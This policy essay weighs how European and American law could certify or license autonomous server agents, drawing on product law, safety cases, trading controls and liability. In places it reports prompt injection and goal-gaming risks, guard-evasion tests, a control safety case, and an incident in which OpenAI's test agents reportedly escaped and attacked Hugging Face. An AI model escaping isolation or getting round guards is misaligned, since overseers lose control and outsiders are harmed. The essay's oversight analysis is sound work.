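No European law requires an outside body to examine the online shop's server agent before it starts work, but several laws still apply to it. Which ones apply depends on what the agent is for, how the shop obtained it and what damage it does. How much system access it has makes little difference.

### European laws that already apply

The AI Act does not define "agent", but *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents meet every part of the Act's definition of an AI system. The Act's main duties, such as risk management and human oversight, apply only to high-risk systems. For software outside regulated products, that classification depends on the area of use. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if it can only read their CVs, while the shop's agent is not high-risk even though it could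 destroy a customer database. The same agent at an electricity company might be high-risk if it served as a safety component of the grid. The European Union has postponed the duties for high-risk areas of use to 2 December 2027.

A few lighter rules remain. People who deal directly with an AI system must be able to tell that it is one, and Nannini and colleagues extend this to people who receive an agent's emails. The Act also requires makers of generative systems to mark synthetic content in machine-readable form. Makers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply.

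Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which began to apply in August 2025. They must document the model, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses systemic risk, its developer must also evaluate it, test it against attacks, report serious incidents and secure it. The Commission's AI Office has confirmed that a model's autonomy and use of tools can determine whether it is classified as posing systemic risk. But these duties concern the model, and its developer does not know which passwords the shop will give the model.

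The Cyber Resilience Act, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), comes closer to covering software agents because it applies to software sold on its own. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. Their remaining duties apply from 11 December 2027.

Whether this Act covers a server agent depends on how the shop gets it, even though the agent could hold the same database password in every case. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's July guidance, the Act applies to software that users receive and operate themselves, and usually not to software they only reach remotely. Another law firm's guide, CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product*, adds that the Act doesn't apply to software a company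 develops for itself and never puts on the market. So the Act covers an agent that a vendor sells for installation on the shop's servers. It leaves out an agent the shop builds for its own use, and normally one that the vendor runs as a web service, though medium-sized and larger cloud providers have security duties under another directive.

Even where the Act applies, it deals with unauthorised access and manipulation. When an agent with valid credentials deletes live records by mistake, no security breach has occurred. Nannini and colleagues also doubt that the EU's general product safety law covers pure software. They conclude that, for agents that are not high-risk, harm from normal operation is "a gap that no ex-ante regime currently fills".

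Data protection law applies to all three versions, because the agent handles customers' details. In February 2026, the Spanish data protection authority published guidance on agents, which Nannini and colleagues summarise. Under its "rule of 2", an agent should have human oversight if it processes untrusted input, accesses sensitive data and takes actions that affect people. The shop's original agent did all three without oversight. The authority also confirmed that the company deploying an agent remains responsible for what the agent does with personal data.

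The 2024 Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. It explicitly covers software, and an injured person does not have to prove that the maker was negligent. However, it provides compensation only for injury, damage to private property and the loss of data that is not used professionally. It would probably cover none of the three main harms in the shop's risk assessment, because the customer records are business data, a leak is an invasion of privacy, and a customer who pays a fraudster suffers a purely financial loss. Nannini and colleagues illustrate the Directive with an agent whose outdated figures lead a client to sell investments at a loss, but the Directive does not seem to cover that loss either, since it is also purely financial.

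### A code for "Agentic AI"

The AI Act's codes for assessment bodies, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XIV*, include AIH 0401 for "other emerging AI technologies not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". The code does not create a requirement, a test or a certificate for agents. The European Union explains in recital 43 that bodies use the technology codes together with codes for particular product laws or for biometric systems. A body might use AIH 0401 for an agent inside a medical device. No product code exists for server maintenance, so a body designated under AIH 0401 would have nothing to certify at the shop. Machinery has no product code either. The list of product codes starts at AIP 0102, presumably because machinery came first until the amendment moved it.

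It is also unclear which agents AIH 0401 covers. Read literally, it covers only systems that the other codes do not, and most current agents fit AIH 0301, the code for generative systems, including those based on general-purpose models. The annex does not define "Agentic AI", though the Commission can amend the list as the technology develops.

### Standards and certificates on offer

European committees are writing standards for the AI Act that would suit agents in some respects. Nannini and colleagues report that the draft on cybersecurity covers the privileges of systems that use tools. In one of its examples, an email agent needs permission to read messages but not to send or delete them. The draft also lists open-ended code execution as a risk. But these standards support the Act's rules for high-risk systems, so the shop would be following them voluntarily.

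In the United States, work on standards for agents is voluntary by design. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, asked for public comments on agents in January 2026. Its questions covered hidden instructions, poisoned data, and agents that satisfy the wording of a goal but defeat its purpose. Identity management, which is how a system determines which agent is acting and on whose authority, was one of six priority areas. NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative the following month. The initiative does not certify products, but companies could write its standards into contracts, and private certifiers could test products against them.

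Companies most often cite certification to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on managing AI within an organisation. This certification provides little evidence about any particular agent, because an auditor can approve a company's procedures without running the software. Nannini and colleagues add that the standard addresses risks to the organisation, whereas the AI Act requires providers to manage risks to other people. Under the standard, a shop might manage its own legal exposure very well and still send customers a false bank account number.

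AIUC-1, which an American insurance start-up introduced in 2025, is more relevant because it combines an audit of a company's controls with attacks on the agent. The result still applies only to the configuration that the testers attacked. If the shop adds a refund tool the next day, nobody has tested the agent that can pay out money. Outside testing of any kind seems to be rare. In an index of 30 agent products cited by Nannini and colleagues, fewer than 10% of developers reported external safety evaluations.

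### Proposals to certify or license

Nannini and colleagues want providers to begin by listing an agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. They would also require dated snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and rules, so that someone can tell ordinary variation from a real change in behaviour. Their strictest conclusion is that a high-risk agent cannot meet the AI Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that cannot be traced. They wrote in April 2026, before the postponement, and those requirements will now apply only from December 2027.

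Their proposal builds on the same framework of EU product law as the Machinery Regulation. They say the "deepest structural tension" in the current rules is that product law treats a modification as an event, such as an update, whereas an agent's behaviour can shift gradually as its memory grows.

Two American bills from 2025 focused on the developers of AI models. California's S.B. 813, as introduced, would have let private bodies certify AI models and applications under state supervision, and would have given certified developers a defence against some injury claims. In the US Senate, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act proposed to bar developers from deploying the most advanced systems unless they took part in a federal testing programme.

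Testing the model makes sense for dangers that come from its abilities, such as skill at breaking into computers. It is less useful for the shop, because the same model may be harmless in a program that drafts product descriptions but dangerous in one with shell access.

### Who would sign

In machinery law, the signature belongs to whoever assembles the parts for a particular use. Four parties share that work for an agent.

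| Party | Counterpart on the press cell | What it would contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Maker of the robot arm | Known weaknesses, test results, notice before a version changes or disappears |
| Maker of the agent product | Engineering firm | Stated limits, risk assessment, guards, stop; signs for the product |
| Tool provider | Supplier of a gripper | A full list of what the tool can do, and permissions that customers can narrow |
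| Deploying company | Factory | Credentials, backups, trained staff; signs if it builds the agent or changes it substantially |

The model developer should not sign a full declaration. A robot arm's maker instead issues a declaration of incorporation, which lists the requirements it has met, and provides assembly instructions. A model developer could likewise declare how often the model followed hidden instructions in tests and warn that the model needs an external guard.

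The AI Act already contains part of this arrangement for high-risk systems. As amended by the Digital Omnibus on AI in July 2026, it requires suppliers of models and tools to agree in writing with the provider of a high-risk system on the information and technical access they will supply. If another company turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, that company becomes the provider. The original provider must then share its documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change. Every provider of a general-purpose agent could add this exclusion to its standard terms, and new providers would then have to find the weaknesses without its help.

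If the shop buys a finished agent and uses it as the manual instructs, the vendor signs the declaration. If the shop builds the agent itself, the shop signs. The shop should also sign if it gives a purchased agent the main database password against the manual's instructions and new guards become necessary, because that is a substantial modification. The Cyber Resilience Act's declaration requires the signer's name and function, so someone, such as the head of IT, would have to be willing to sign for the agent's permissions.

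### A minimal scheme

A workable scheme could set its duties by system access, since that limits how much harm an agent can do.

| What the agent can do | Example | Duty before use |
|---|---|---|
| Read data that is not confidential | Reports disk temperatures | None beyond existing law |
| Make changes that the company can undo and that harm nobody outside it | Moves old logs to a holding area | Own assessment, technical file, signed declaration |
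| Cause irreversible harm, or harm to outsiders | Deletes records, reads customer data or writes to customers | The same, with guards that an outside body has examined |

The level must depend on what the agent's credentials allow, including in combination, not on its approved tasks. Otherwise a company could approve only modest tasks but leave the agent with administrator access. The scheme would operate alongside the AI Act because access is a poor guide to some harms. For example, an agent that can only read CVs may still discriminate against some applicants.

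The essential requirements could be short and, as in Annex III, state results:

- The signer lists the agent's tasks and everything it can reach, and assesses what could go wrong.
- The agent has no access that those tasks do not need.
- A guard that the agent cannot alter checks irreversible actions before they run, and blocks them if the guard itself fails.
- A person can stop the agent and everything it has started, and bring the system to a safe state.
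- The company records versions and actions, and repeats its tests after changing the model, a tool or a permission.

The shop would assess most of this itself. The outside body would examine the guards, mainly the isolated environment and the gateway. It could cut the gateway's connection and check that commands stop, or run a hostile program with the agent's credentials and have it try to change the gateway's rules or erase the gateway's log. These tests don't require predicting what a language model will decide. A learned model that vets commands would not pass such an examination today, so the shop could add such a model only behind fixed limits.

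The Cyber Resilience Act already works partly this way. Most products need only the maker's own assessment, and an ordinary server agent would probably be among them. But Annex III of the Act lists as important several products that a shop would put around an agent. Software that manages privileged access is in Class I, where the maker may assess its own product only if it follows a suitable standard, specification or certification scheme. Class II, which always requires outside assessment, includes firewalls, as well as hypervisors and container runtimes, the programs that create isolated environments.

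Certification under the Act is an imperfect fit for software agents. A certified firewall resists intruders, but it may not have been tested with an agent inside trying to get out. Much container software is open source, and the Act does not cover versions that nobody sells commercially. The Act also classifies products by their core function, and CMS notes that secondary functions do not change the class. A vendor that builds the gateway into its agent could therefore assess the whole package itself, whereas the same gateway might need an outside examination if sold separately. Machinery law closes this gap for learned safety systems by listing embedded ones too, and a scheme for agents should do the same.

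### Five objections

Developers release new models far more often than an examiner can repeat a full assessment, so a certificate covering the whole agent would be out of date almost at once. A certificate for the gateway lasts longer, because the gateway's rules need not change when the shop switches models. The shop would only repeat its own tests. However, a stronger model may find a flaw in the gateway that its predecessor missed, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Certificates for guards should therefore expire quickly, and examiners should repeat their attacks with the strongest models available. The Cyber Resilience Act imposes a milder duty. According to Orrick, makers must review whether new threats require different tests and may not simply repeat the old ones.

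Assessors are scarce. The first obligations under the Cyber Resilience Act began to apply only in June 2026, according to Linklaters' *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), and few bodies seem ready to assess learned safety systems in machines. But there are far fewer guards than agents. If 20,000 companies ran agents behind 40 gateway products, and each product needed a yearly examination, assessors would have 40 cases a year instead of 20,000. Assessors would still need to be good at breaking into systems, and the companies that make agents want to hire the same people.

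The lack of standards is harder to overcome. Nannini and colleagues report that none of the 26 product-specific standards planned for the Cyber Resilience Act covers AI agents, and that the committee for web browsers excluded browsers with agent functions. Most of the general technical standards are due on 30 October 2027, about six weeks before the Act applies in full. Nannini and colleagues expect a standard to take another 6 to 12 months after publication to give a presumption of conformity. For Class I products, the delay also increases demand for assessors, because makers must use an assessor when they have no standard or equivalent to follow.

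A certification scheme for agents could start with the guards, because a committee can write a pass-or-fail test for a requirement such as "no command runs while the gateway is down". Buyers need not wait for legislation, since the Cyber Resilience Act allows them to demand more than the legal minimum. Nannini and colleagues argue that adequate methods for evaluating the behaviour of the agent itself do not yet exist. Certifying an agent as "safe" would therefore go beyond what anyone can test.

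The developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, may not know who uses it, and users can remove its safety training. A scheme that certified models would do little to control such users. A scheme based on access would do more, because the company that connects a model to its servers would sign the declaration, whichever model it used. That company would have less help, since there may be nobody to answer its questions about the model's weaknesses. The AI Act's exemption from written agreements for open-source suppliers does not cover general-purpose models, but a developer could hardly sign agreements with thousands of anonymous downloaders. A declaration also would not stop criminals from using agents to do harm. The police would have to deal with them, as they do with criminals who use machinery.

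The objection about agents built in-house is the most serious. An administrator can make one in an afternoon from a model subscription, a page of instructions and a few credentials. The Cyber Resilience Act exempts such software. Machinery law does not exempt machines built in-house, and a scheme for agents should follow that rule. Enforcement would be much weaker, though, because a labour inspector can see an unfenced press but not an agent running on a server, and the agent's owner may not think of it as a product. Authorities would probably learn of many such agents only after an accident.

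### Safety cases

In a safety case, the operator argues that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use, and supports each step with evidence. The usual procedure is to check a product against a list of requirements. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore installations after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988.

For the server agent, the main claim might be that it cannot permanently destroy customer records. The shop would divide this into smaller claims that the agent's database account cannot delete from the customer tables, that no other account the agent can use can do so, and that staff can restore a backup the agent cannot access. The evidence would be a permissions report, a search for stray passwords and the result of last month's trial restoration. A reviewer could then challenge the weakest part of the argument,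 perhaps by asking whether the agent can persuade an administrator to run a script.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and Redwood Research sketched such an argument in 2025 for an agent working inside an AI company, without assuming that the agent was well behaved. Testers would try to make the agent leak data past the company's safeguards, to find out whether the safeguards held against deliberate attempts. This addresses a problem the usual machine-safety methods have with a component that tries to get around its safeguards.

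Safety cases need no ready-made standard and suit agents built in-house, but they are only as good as the people who write and challenge them. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that its safety case had missed the danger, and that those involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. A small shop could easily make the same mistake if it writes its own safety case and nobody else reads it.

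### Limits on automated trading

Stock markets have controlled autonomous software for years, although this software places orders rather than running shell commands. EU rules that have applied since January 2018 require investment firms that use trading algorithms to check orders before they reach the market. Firms set limits on price, order value, order size and the number of messages, and must be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. They must also test algorithms away from the live market, monitor them in real time and review their controls every year.

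In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a similar rule in 2010 for brokers with direct access to exchanges. The broker must generally keep the controls under its direct and exclusive control, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply. This certification is similar to a declaration of conformity, except that the signer is responsible for controls in use rather than a product on sale.

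These rules apply whether a firm bought its algorithm or wrote it, so they avoid the gap for in-house software. They also do not depend on how the algorithm works, so a limit on order size applies equally to a simple formula and a neural network.

The rules do not guarantee that a firm has working controls. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital sent out millions of orders while processing 212 from customers. The firm lost more than 460 million dollars in about 45 minutes. The SEC's rule was already in force, but the agency found that Knight lacked adequate controls at the point where orders left its system. Staff had also failed to act on 97 automatic emails about an error that were sent before trading opened.

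A trading order is easier to check than a server command because it has a price and a quantity. The shop's caps on emails, spending and deleted records work the same way, but many commands contain nothing to count. Markets also have a natural checkpoint, since every order has to pass through an exchange or a broker. The nearest equivalents for the shop are its database, mail provider and cloud host, which could enforce limits even if the shop forgot to.

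### Liability after harm

Legislators could also let companies run agents as they like and make them pay for any damage the agents cause. This needs no assessors or standards, and a company that knows its own servers may find better precautions than a committee would. Liability deters less if the company cannot pay, the harm is hard to trace, or each victim loses too little to sue. Insurance could help, but according to an analysis cited by Nannini and colleagues, traditional insurers are withdrawing through broad exclusions for AI, and specialist insurers cover only narrow risks.

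California is testing this approach in a lawsuit over the attack on Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because the company used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and ignored or missed warnings. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

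Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that California wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up profits from those practices. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards that followed the incident. No court has yet decided who is right.

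If California wins, the judge may have to specify what counts as adequate isolation and monitoring, as essential requirements and standards do in product law. The judge would be setting those terms for one company, months after the attack, using evidence that the company largely controls. The complaint accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide detailed information about the other incidents. Under a certification scheme, a technical file would have existed from the start, and an authority could have asked for it.

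Advance requirements can also make liability more effective. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage they suffered. Hardly any such requirements apply to agents like the shop's, so a claimant would usually have to prove the defect another way. S.B. 813 would instead have made certification a defence for the developer. That is risky for agents, because the certificate might protect a developer even if the examiners had never seen the configuration that caused the harm.

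Certification before sale would probably not have prevented the July attack. OpenAI was testing unreleased models, and the AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market. The Machinery Regulation similarly excludes machines built for research and temporary use in laboratories. That exclusion is reasonable for a prototype press, which can injure only people near it, but an agent under test can harm people elsewhere if its isolation fails. The trading rules offer a better starting point because they require a firm to have controls as soon as its software can send orders to a real market, even if the firm never sells that software.
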